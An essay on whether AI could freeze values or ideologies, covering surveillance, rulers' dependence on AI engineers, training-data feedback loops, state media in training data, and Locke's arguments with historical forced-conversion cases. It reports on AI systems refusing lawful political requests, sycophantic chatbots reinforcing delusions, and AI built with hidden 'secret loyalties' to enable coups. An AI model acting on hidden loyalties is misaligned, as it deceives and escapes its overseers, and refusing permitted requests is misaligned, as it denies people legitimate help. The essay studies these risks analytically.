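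Gunitsky's example of surveillance is China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well. The officials it monitored pressured local governments, which began rolling it back in 2019. The case supports both sides of the argument, because AI could find misconduct that officials wanted to hide, but those officials still had enough power to get rid of the system.

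Officials may not keep the power to block systems like Zero Trust. Maria Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians can't fully see what they think or do. AI can now combine and analyse records that used to be kept in separate systems, which lets leaders find and punish disloyal officials on a large scale. If Nagawa is right, Zero Trust may have failed because it was introduced while officials were still strong enough to block it.

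Replacing officials with AI would avoid the problem altogether. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and pointed out that nobody can arrest them or search their homes. They also can't protest on air, as a Russian television editor did two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. Neither country has yet shown that it can govern this way.

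Gunitsky and Schneier think such plans would leave the ruler dependent on a much smaller group. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. They can decide which threats the system flags and which reports reach the ruler. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors and later sold the throne to the highest bidder.

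A disloyal engineer could help overthrow a ruler without attacking him. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on the security services to find out what was happening. In a future revolt, the warnings might come from software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay an alert by a few hours, or let a recognition system fail at the right moment. The ruler might not realise he had been betrayed until it was too late.

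The Russian government already treats these workers as hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving in 2022, it offered them conscription deferments, subsidised their mortgages and gave their companies tax exemptions. Gunitsky's explanation is that a government can't know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them happy, even if only a few end up running the important systems.

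In many autocracies the engineers would also be foreign, since most of these countries can't build the most advanced AI themselves. The UAE's flagship data centre in Abu Dhabi will be operated by OpenAI and Oracle, American companies subject to American law. The US government could use its power over such companies to restrict foreign access, as it did in June 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, recounts that Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June, and that three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using it. The company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. An autocrat whose police and ministries relied on the model would have gone without it for almost three weeks.

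Foreign staff have advantages too. Gunitsky points out that rulers have long used foreign guards to prevent coups, from the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors to the foreign battalion that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid for in 2011. Outsiders usually have no local following and can't easily take power. A ruler who worries more about Washington could instead download an open model, which its developer can't turn off. Chinese companies make some of the most widely used ones. But the ruler would still need chips and people who knew how to run the model.

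The obvious reply is that this argument holds only while AI needs human maintainers. Gunitsky limits the claim to "the foreseeable future" and mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects fully autonomous systems soon. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start from AGI, which by definition could do the engineers' jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that an institution's leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, and that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. The last human engineers might therefore be able to betray the ruler by building a hidden loyalty into the systems that replace them.

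If the engineers succeeded, the ruler would lose power, but the world could still end up locked into one ideology. The systems would enforce whatever the engineers wanted, perhaps for just as long. The original praetorians removed several emperors, and the empire carried on under new ones. The threat from engineers is therefore a good reason for a dictator to be nervous, but a weaker reason to expect the control to end.

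### Competition and cultural evolution

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published on Overcoming Bias. He argues that immortal AI would not be enough to fix values in place. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal, and individuals change theirs within a lifetime. Software can be copied forever, but it "rots", working less well as it ages. Hanson also doubts that an AI would store its values separately, where learning could not affect them.

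Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly answer this, because their institution would keep untouched copies of its original AI and consult them. Hanson's examples suggest why that might be difficult. A nation can preserve its constitution word for word while its people come to want something else, and an old program can stay the same while everything it has to work with changes. But neither example involves an institution whose enforcers were designed never to change their goals, so the examples show that immortality isn't enough to guarantee stability, but not that stability is impossible.

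Immortality doesn't give anyone control of the world either. Hanson can easily imagine many immortal powers competing, and notes that bacteria compete even though biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal. As long as several powers exist, each has to keep up with the others. Suppose two states start equally rich, but one has a creed that forbids some useful technology. If its economy grows by 2% a year and its rival's by 3%, the rival will be about 2.7 times as rich after a century and 130 times as rich after five centuries. The orthodox state would probably have to relax its creed or lose its independence long before then.

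But competition only works against beliefs that put their holders at a disadvantage. It may not affect a creed that has no bearing on wealth or power, and it may favour one that makes people work harder, have more children or fight better. Hanson accepts that in a stable universe competition could eventually make the "fittest" values the most common everywhere, and that those values might then stop changing. This would be a kind of lock-in that nobody chose, and he expects it to take much longer than lock-in by a central power.

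Against this, MacAskill argues in the book Hanson was reviewing that a hegemon (a state, company or coalition that no rival can challenge militarily or economically) would remove the competition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the same of a world government. Competition could even produce the hegemon. MacAskill expects that if nobody restrained competition, the ideologies that created the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others.

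Hanson mostly disagrees about how likely this is. The only route to world domination in the book that he finds even remotely adequate is what he calls "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he has long been sceptical of it. MacAskill thinks slower routes could also work, in which several AI systems, or an organisation using AI, gain an overwhelming lead.

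*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future. This assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

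The estimate comes from guesses and a simple model that also relies on guesses, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It also concerns control by a tiny group, which is different from domination by one creed, since a large coalition could impose an orthodoxy and 24 rulers could disagree about religion. But even if the true figure is half as large, Hanson's objection doesn't make lock-in negligible.

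Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedies could make things worse. MacAskill proposes limits on competition between countries, including rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, so that humanity has time to work out which values are best. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce such limits could itself lock in values. Both think that removing competition makes lock-in more likely, but they disagree about who is most likely to remove it.

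Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This does little to address worries about lock-in that lasts for millions of years.

### Which objections would survive AGI

The calibration dilemma mostly concerns present AI, although its arithmetic would stay the same. False alarms are dangerous today because governments need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The regime that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would not need them, so false alarms and missed dissidents would both do it little harm. It would still have to detect disloyalty among its AI systems. False alarms about those systems would also do little harm, since the regime could restore a suspect system to a tested state without making anyone angry. But missing a disloyal system could be far worse than missing a human dissident,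 because the AI systems would control the weapons.

Rulers would also depend on engineers mainly before AGI, though any hidden loyalties built into the AI would outlast the people who put them there. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, rulers will still need people, and those people can refuse orders. But AGI as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it could do every job in a bureaucracy, so rulers could choose to keep some humans and still replace them later.

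AGI would not weaken competition between states unless a hegemon emerged. States with equally capable AI could still outgrow, threaten and influence one another, and a creed that slowed one state down would still put it at a disadvantage. Hanson's doubts about stable values would apply even under a hegemon, because a regime with no rivals would still depend on AI systems that had to keep learning without their values changing.

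## The view that values could harden without anyone imposing them

Values could also become fixed without a ruler imposing them, because AI systems learn from what people write, and people then learn from those systems. If each repetition of a view counts as new evidence for it, a population could become very sure of something nobody has checked.

### How a loop creates false confidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* makes this precise with a model of a group trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly takes measurements, which contain random errors, and tells one AI system what they currently believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs into a report, and each person combines that report with their own measurements. They treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The AI's next report includes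 this excess weight, and each round adds more.

Meanwhile, people keep taking measurements, which will eventually correct any error unless the feedback loop grows faster than the new evidence. Whether it does depends on the product of three numbers: the number of people, the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the product is below 1, the feedback fades and everyone finds the truth, but if it is above 1, the feedback grows and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 on each side are enough to push the product above 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

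The result is weaker than it sounds. The proof counts any answer that isn't exactly right as wrong, so the group could end up very close to the truth. The number of people matters so much because the AI adds up its users' beliefs as separate evidence and becomes more confident with every user. If it averaged them instead, with weights that added up to 1, the group would pass the threshold only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The paper acknowledges that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. It also leaves open how fact-checking, or knowledge an AI gets from sources other than people, would affect the loop.

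The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model played 100 people and the AI authority they consulted. The characters started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the authority read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the characters revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. Opinion on every topic converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 were opposite extremes. Opinions about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two opposing camps, with an average of about 0.5, and ended close to 0.9. But the characters never met new evidence, and one model played all of them, so the simulation shows only what the loop can do when nothing opposes it.

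### Evidence from real conversations

The evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. The researchers extracted 5.4 million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad subjects near the root. Their main analysis covers only the concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

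They measure diversity by taking pairs of concepts from users' messages and finding the smallest branch that contains both. Unrelated concepts share only the large branches near the root. The score runs on a logarithmic scale from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that the smallest branch containing a typical pair has about a thousand concepts.

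If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the data cover. But over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper mostly reports its direction and statistical significance. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences in time, language and habits. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07). One significant result was a fall of 0.106 in the entropy of users' topics, a measure of how evenly they spread their attention.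 That is equivalent to roughly 7 to 10% fewer topics after each change, depending on which logarithm base the researchers used.

They describe this as partial support for their hypothesis. They look for sudden bends in a trend and assume that other influences change smoothly, but something else may have changed at the same time, and they aren't certain why diversity fell. Their measure is also based on the subjects people raise. These may be a poor guide to people's beliefs, since someone can stop asking ChatGPT about religion without changing their religion.

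The loop also requires new models to inherit views from older ones. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained each generation on text written by the previous one. The trait usually faded or stayed at the same strength. It grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. It grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, which resembles a company continually updating a chatbot to suit its users.

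This makes runaway amplification less likely, but values only have to persist to become locked in. With enough data, some traits lasted for at least 20 generations.

### State media in the training data

A government can influence this loop without controlling an AI company. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in six studies, five of them about China. They first compared an open collection of Chinese web text, of the kind developers use for training, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents in the collection (1.64%) shared long passages with these articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known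 government or news sites, so most of the text had reached the collection indirectly.

The second study gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so they had probably seen the state media articles in training.

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its training on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. The original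 model answered that China is an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted news answered that it is not and cited the "people's democracy".

In their fourth and fifth studies, Waight and colleagues asked commercial models political questions in Chinese and English, first using their own questions and then those of real users. In a blind test, human raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, according to the paper's companion website.

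The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English, but the language made little difference where the press was free. Countries without a free press differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media is the best explanation for all of them together.

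They tested the commercial models in 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model in the test was still more favourable about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed state-media phrases much more often than the older ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was very favourable in both languages.

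Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. Chinese officials wanted to shape what people read, and AI companies collected the resulting text because it was free and plentiful. The same could happen with any large institution that makes its writing easy to obtain, and Waight and colleagues give religious denominations as an example.

Independent publishers seem to have made the imbalance worse by trying to protect their work. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that among pages from state-owned and public media in English training data, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the latest jump to independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages. State-owned and public media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but they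 supply 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, so speakers of smaller languages are probably much more exposed to them.

### What models refuse to do

Models can also affect politics by refusing to help. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. They set the same requests in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The four main models from Chinese developers refused 86% of the requests about China and about a quarter of the others.

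These models also refused to help people organise more often than they refused to help them express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise support for the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This resembles Chinese censorship, which earlier research found to be stricter about collective action than about criticism.

Chinese regulation is an obvious possible explanation, since it requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. But the study can't isolate its effect, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data, technical design and safety training. Changing the place names shows that a model treats China differently, but not why. Developers may be cautious because the rules are uncertain, safety training on other subjects may have affected answers about China, or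 the models may have learned the pattern from state media. The American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23% of requests about China and almost none of the others, and Chinese regulation can't easily explain that.

When people copy a model, they also copy the refusals trained into it. Restrictions that suit one government could therefore spread to other countries without anyone there choosing them.

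### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system or government tries to take it. In the paper's account, institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mainly because they depend on human work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to give people what they want. Those that keep humans in charge anyway may lose out to competitors that don't.

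One comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to give them a say, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could put many more governments in this position. Taxing AI profits to support people who lose their jobs might even make the political problem worse, because people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

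Ideologies have always needed people to spread them and act on them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. If AI systems spread and acted on an ideology instead, it could survive however much it harmed people.

Dependence on human labour has never guaranteed decent treatment, since slave economies depended on it too. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies did terrible things while relying on people, but argue that this reliance still left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that didn't meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out another assumption, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted.

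Even if the argument is right, it mostly concerns who can change society's values, and those values might still change. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change and produce more extreme ideologies before people have learned to resist them. That could make it less certain than it is now which values will prevail, the opposite of lock-in. Values would still lock in if the changes later stopped and people no longer had the power to restart them.

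### Many orthodoxies instead of one

AI could also preserve beliefs by keeping communities apart. Parents in a strict religious community who want to protect their children's faith have to check books and websites, find suitable teachers, and often accept worse entertainment. Their children may also struggle to find work outside the community. AI could remove most of these difficulties. It could write excellent novels that never question the faith, teach mathematics and physics but not evolution, and check every message a child receives. If AI did most of the world's work and governments shared out the income, the children wouldn't need outside jobs.

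Parents may also have better reasons to isolate their children than they do now. AI could make outside media more addictive and manipulation easier to tailor to each person. Protecting a child from this would be sensible, but a filter that blocks a manipulative chatbot can also block a geology textbook.

Some people would give up false beliefs once AI helped them examine the evidence. But people whose identity depends on a belief may care more about keeping it than about following the evidence, and they could switch to an AI that supported it. A community could even ask its AI which ideas most often cause doubt and how to keep children from encountering them.

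Theoretical models also suggest that AI could produce either one norm or many. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writers who share an AI assistant converge on a single style under some assumptions, but each settles into a separate style under others. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" that could affect a single person. An assistant earns its user's trust by closely matching their preferences, and its influence then keeps them attached to the preferences it learned earlier.

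A thousand closed communities inside a changing society would not amount to global value lock-in, which depends on the values of the powerful, but they would still matter a great deal to the children growing up in them. They would probably be easier to open up than an AI-run world government, because they would need the surrounding state to leave them alone. That state could instead insist that children meet outsiders and be free to leave.

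### Does narrower output mean narrower belief?

There is reasonable evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. Other experiments found less variety in collaborative writing and brainstorming. But people can accept an AI's wording or plot without adopting its values. This resembles the difference between conformity and conviction, except that here people conform because it is convenient.

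Conversations with AI can also change beliefs without making people more alike. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. A user proposes an idea, the chatbot supplies examples that fit it, and the user takes them as new evidence. On average, the exchange doesn't change the chance that someone picks a particular idea. So the range of opinion in a population could stay the same while each person became surer of their own view.

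Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found signs of such reinforcement in the chat logs of people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which person and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person mainly drove the delusion. Over time, the strongest influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. These users were very unusual, so the finding is weak evidence of how ordinary political or religious beliefs develop.

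People may also slow the convergence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised one another's stories. Groups made up only of AI systems lost diversity, while groups that included people kept more of it. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), nobody has studied what happens when people's more uniform output trains the next generation of AI. Companies can save old text and filter out AI writing, but neither would help if people had already started to think more like the AI.

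### Would rival models help?

Competing AI models might protect dissenting views as Europe's rival states once did, but only if the models learn from different sources.

The threshold in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* shows why. Suppose 99 people share one AI, with weights of 0.15 on each side. The product is 99 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2.2, so the group locks in an error. If three AI systems all learn from all 99 people, and each person splits their trust equally among the three, the total is still 2.2 and competition does not prevent the lock-in. If each system instead learns only from its own 33 users, who rely only on that system, the product falls to about 0.74 and all three groups eventually find the truth.

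Today's models are closer to the first kind of competition, because they learn from much of the same web. That may be why Messing found the same tilt in every current model. They also draw on similar sources when they search for news. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) covers seven AI systems. When the question was in a country's national language, state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to that country's news outlets, compared with 6.0% when it was in English.

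Developers can correct some of this. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. But a false story is easier to correct than a favourable tone, because a model can check a specific claim against other reports.

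Competition could also give people less reason to reconsider their beliefs. Companies want to keep their users, and many users like to hear that they are right. If people choose whichever model agrees with them, having more models will preserve disagreement between groups but make people less likely to change their minds.

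## Whether belief itself can be compelled

An official creed is easier to keep in place if people believe it than if they only pretend to. The best-known argument that governments can't compel belief is in John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). Locke wrote it in exile in the Dutch Republic, shortly after Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes and sent soldiers to make French Protestants convert.

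Locke argued that a ruler's power consists of outward force, such as fines, prison and execution, while faith requires inward persuasion. A threat gives nobody a reason to think a doctrine is true. If an officer threatens to shoot a man unless he sincerely believes by midnight that Paris is in Spain, the man can say he believes it, but he can't make himself believe it. Persecuting people to save their souls is therefore irrational by the ruler's own standards, because it cannot achieve that aim.

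Locke had once used much the same premise to defend religious uniformity. Vernon's introduction to the collection *Locke on Toleration* describes two tracts that Locke wrote around 1660, when the English monarchy returned. Locke argued in them that a ruler may impose forms of worship, partly because he can command only outward behaviour and so leaves his subjects' consciences alone. So even if force can't change belief, a ruler who wants only order may still have a reason to use it.

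### Proast's reply

The Oxford chaplain Jonas Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), accepted that force can't convince anyone directly. But he argued that it could work "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments that they would otherwise ignore and that could then convince them.

Proast thought most people needed this push. They pick up a religion from their upbringing, from people they admire or for worldly advantage, then grow fond of it because it is theirs. When challenged, they study only their own side's defences and become more confident. He thought gentle advice doesn't reach such people, but a penalty might make them ask whether their religion is worth the trouble.

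Proast was restating an old case in a milder form. Goldie's *Locke on Religious Toleration* explains that Augustine had read Christ's words "compel them to come in" as permission for coercion, and that this became the main text for Christian persecutors. Proast rejected burning, maiming and ruinous fines because they make victims hate the religion that hurts them and lead spectators to sympathise with the victims. He wanted only enough force to make a person of ordinary good sense weigh the question carefully, though he declined to say how much that was.

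In *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (1690), Locke pointed out that Proast had already conceded that severe persecution doesn't work. He also argued that moderate penalties would hit the wrong people. A law against dissenters punishes those who have thought hard about religion and still disagree, while it spares those who go to the official church without thinking. A court can see whether someone attends church but not whether they have considered an argument, so in practice the punishment stops when they conform. In *A third letter for toleration*, Locke wrote that nothing is easier than to profess a religion in words, and nothing harder than "to subdue the Heart".

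These are good objections to Proast's policy, but they don't show that force can't affect belief. In *Why Shouldn't We Compel Them to Come In?*, Jolley (2017) compares Proast's point with the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that people can't believe at will, but can go to Mass and spend time with believers, and may come to believe as a result. A government can force people to do these things, so it may be able to change what they believe.

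Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, develops this into the main modern criticism of Locke. A government can't command a belief, but it can control much of what leads to one, including the books people can find and the teachers they hear. Waldron calls Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing", and complains that it addresses the persecutor's interest in being rational more than the victim's interest in being left alone. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, thinks the complaint about interests badly misreads Locke.

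Proast and Waldron seem right that force can, in principle, influence belief indirectly. Locke's best reply was that in practice officials can't tell whether people have considered the arguments or merely sat through them, and AI may weaken that reply. A system that questioned someone about the official doctrine for an hour a day would be much better than a seventeenth-century magistrate at telling whether they had understood the arguments, though it might still struggle to tell whether they had accepted them.

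Locke also thought a ruler could teach and argue like anyone else, as long as he didn't back his arguments with penalties. A government that gave every citizen a very persuasive AI assistant would therefore not be using force in Locke's sense, even if the assistant changed far more minds than prison ever had.

### Which of Locke's arguments survive

*Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration* (2022) divides Locke's case into claims that religious coercion is impossible, impermissible and inadvisable. If a government could reliably produce whatever belief it wanted, whether by schooling, AI persuasion or designing new minds to agree, the claim of impossibility would be false, but most of the rest of his case would stand.

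Locke argues that coercion is impermissible because nobody has given rulers authority over souls. God did not, and the people could not, since no one can "so far abandon the care of his own salvation" as to let a prince choose their faith. Mack, in an essay also called *Locke on Toleration*, treats this as a claim about what a rational person would authorise. The argument would largely hold even if belief could be engineered, because having an effective method doesn't give anyone the right to use it. It would lose part of its support, though, because Locke also writes in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* that no one could conform their faith to another person's orders even if they wanted to, and engineered belief would make that possible.

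Locke's argument that coercion is inadvisable holds up best, because in it he accepts, for the sake of argument, that penalties can change minds. Rulers disagree about religion, and Locke thought only one religion was true. If twenty rulers successfully impose twenty different creeds, at least nineteen lead their subjects into error, and whether people are saved depends on where they were born. More effective methods of coercion make this worse, because they leave the subjects less able to discover the mistake. A ruler who is certain of his creed will not think he is one of the nineteen. Under a world government there would be only one creed, but if that creed were wrong, everyone would be in error.

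*Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution* (Bou-Habib, 2003) argues that Locke's main point was about motives. On this reading, coercion fails because it can't give people the right intentions, even if it gives them the right beliefs. This argument holds against fines and soldiers, but it is less clear that it would hold against a technology that could shape motives too. One could reply that a motive someone else installed is not really the believer's own, but that is an argument about autonomy and needs its own defence.

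*Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* argues that the ineffectiveness of persecution plays only a supporting part in Locke's theory. If so, Proast damaged the theory less than Waldron supposes. But the claim that persecution is ineffective matters most to whether a creed could become permanent. Locke's other arguments give rulers reasons not to engineer belief, but rulers can ignore them. Only the claim that belief can't be engineered offered protection against rulers determined to try, so it is worth checking against cases where rulers tried.

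### Spain's Moriscos

When Granada, the last Muslim state in Spain, surrendered in 1492, the treaty guaranteed its people the right to keep their religion. The first archbishop, Hernando de Talavera, relied on preaching and encouraged his clergy to learn Arabic, but he won few converts. In 1499 Cardinal Cisneros began mass baptisms. Muslims revolted, and the Crown decided the revolt had cancelled the treaty. Muslims in Castile had to choose between baptism and exile in 1502, and those in the lands of the Crown of Aragon had faced the same choice by 1526. Spaniards called the converts and their descendants Moriscos.

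The baptisms were quick, but the teaching that should have followed was slow and patchy. Morisco parishes were poor, and few priests spoke Arabic. The Crown and the Church founded schools for Morisco children, but these reached only a small minority. In Valencia, landowners who depended on Morisco labour often protected them from the Inquisition. The Crown banned the Arabic language and Moorish dress in Granada in 1526, then took a large payment to suspend the ban for about forty years. When Philip II enforced it, the Moriscos of Granada rebelled, and he scattered roughly 80,000 of them across Castile.

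Many Moriscos conformed without believing. In 1504 a Muslim jurist in North Africa advised them that they could attend Mass, and even drink wine, if Christians forced them to and they inwardly rejected it. Families copied Islamic texts in Spanish using Arabic letters, and builders have since found some of these books hidden in the walls and floors of old houses. Between 1609 and 1614 Philip III expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, most of whose families had been officially Christian for more than eighty years.

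The expulsion is good evidence that the government thought it had failed, but weaker evidence of what the Moriscos believed. Their practice varied a great deal, and many in Castile spoke only Spanish and lived much like their neighbours. Trevor Dadson's *Tolerance and Coexistence in Early Modern Spain* (2014) describes a town in La Mancha whose Moriscos had assimilated so well that many came back after the expulsion, with help from their Christian neighbours. The authorities also kept some young children behind for Christian families to raise, so even people who had given up on the parents thought they could still make Christians of the children.

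### Bohemia after 1620

In 1620, perhaps nine in ten people in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, were not Catholic. Most were Lutherans or belonged to churches descended from the fifteenth-century reformer Jan Hus. That year a Catholic army crushed a revolt by the Protestant nobles at the Battle of White Mountain, and the Habsburg emperor Ferdinand II set out to make the whole country Catholic.

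Ferdinand began with leaders and institutions. He executed 27 leaders of the revolt in 1621, expelled the Protestant clergy over the next few years, and gave much of the nobles' land to loyal Catholics. The Jesuits took over Prague's university in 1622. In 1627 Ferdinand made Catholicism the only legal Christian faith and told nobles and townspeople to convert or leave. Peasants had no right to leave. Soldiers lodged with families who resisted, and priests gave people slips of paper to prove they had confessed at Easter.

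Most of the population conformed outwardly within a few decades. Changing their beliefs took longer, and the Church spent far more effort on it than Spain had on the Moriscos. Jesuits ran schools and toured the villages on missions. One of them, Antonín Koniáš, reputedly burned tens of thousands of books in the eighteenth century. Howard Louthan, in *Converting Bohemia* (2009), attributes much of the conversion to gentler methods, including pilgrimages, music, and the cult of a local saint, John of Nepomuk, which let people be good Catholics and proud Bohemians at the same time.

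In 1781 Emperor Joseph II allowed Protestants to worship again, which gives a rare check on the result. In the following years about 80,000 people in Bohemia and neighbouring Moravia registered as Protestants, roughly 2% of the population. Others probably stayed hidden, because registering was awkward and officials discouraged it. Even if the true number was three times as high, the great majority no longer wanted the religion of their ancestors, and plenty of evidence shows sincere Catholic devotion among them.

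The campaign was easier because the old churches had been divided among themselves and because many of the most committed Protestants went into exile, so the government didn't have to convert them. A commonly repeated estimate is that perhaps 150,000 people left. The result was not permanent. More than a million Czechs left the Catholic Church within a few years of independence in 1918, many because they associated it with Habsburg rule. Few had Protestant parents, so this was a new loss of faith rather than a return to Protestant beliefs kept in secret.

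### Japan's hidden Christians

Catholic missionaries arrived in Japan in 1549, and by the early seventeenth century there were about 300,000 Japanese Christians. The shogun's government, which feared that they would side with foreign powers, banned the religion throughout the country in 1614. It expelled or killed the missionaries and tortured believers until they renounced their faith, because a priest who recanted discouraged his followers more than a martyr did.

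The later system was more bureaucratic. Every household had to register with a Buddhist temple, whose priest regularly certified that no one in the household was Christian. Neighbouring households were responsible for one another, and the government paid informers. In the areas they suspected most, officials made people step on an image of Christ or Mary. By the mid-1640s no Christian priests were left.

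Some villages around Nagasaki and on nearby islands kept the faith anyway. Lay leaders baptised children, kept the calendar of feasts and taught prayers by heart. Villagers stepped on the images every year, then went home and recited a prayer of contrition. In 1865 a group of them told a French priest in Nagasaki, who had come to serve foreigners, that they shared his faith. Roughly 30,000 hidden Christians emerged around this time, about 250 years after the ban. The government exiled more than 3,000 of them before it stopped enforcing the ban in 1873.

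This was at most a partial triumph of conviction over force. The number of believers had fallen from about 300,000 to 30,000 while Japan's total population had roughly doubled, so most Christian families must have given up the faith at some point. Those who held on had also changed. Some of their prayers, originally in Latin or Portuguese, had become strings of sounds that nobody understood. Perhaps half of the hidden Christians refused to rejoin the Catholic Church because they preferred the religion their parents had taught them.

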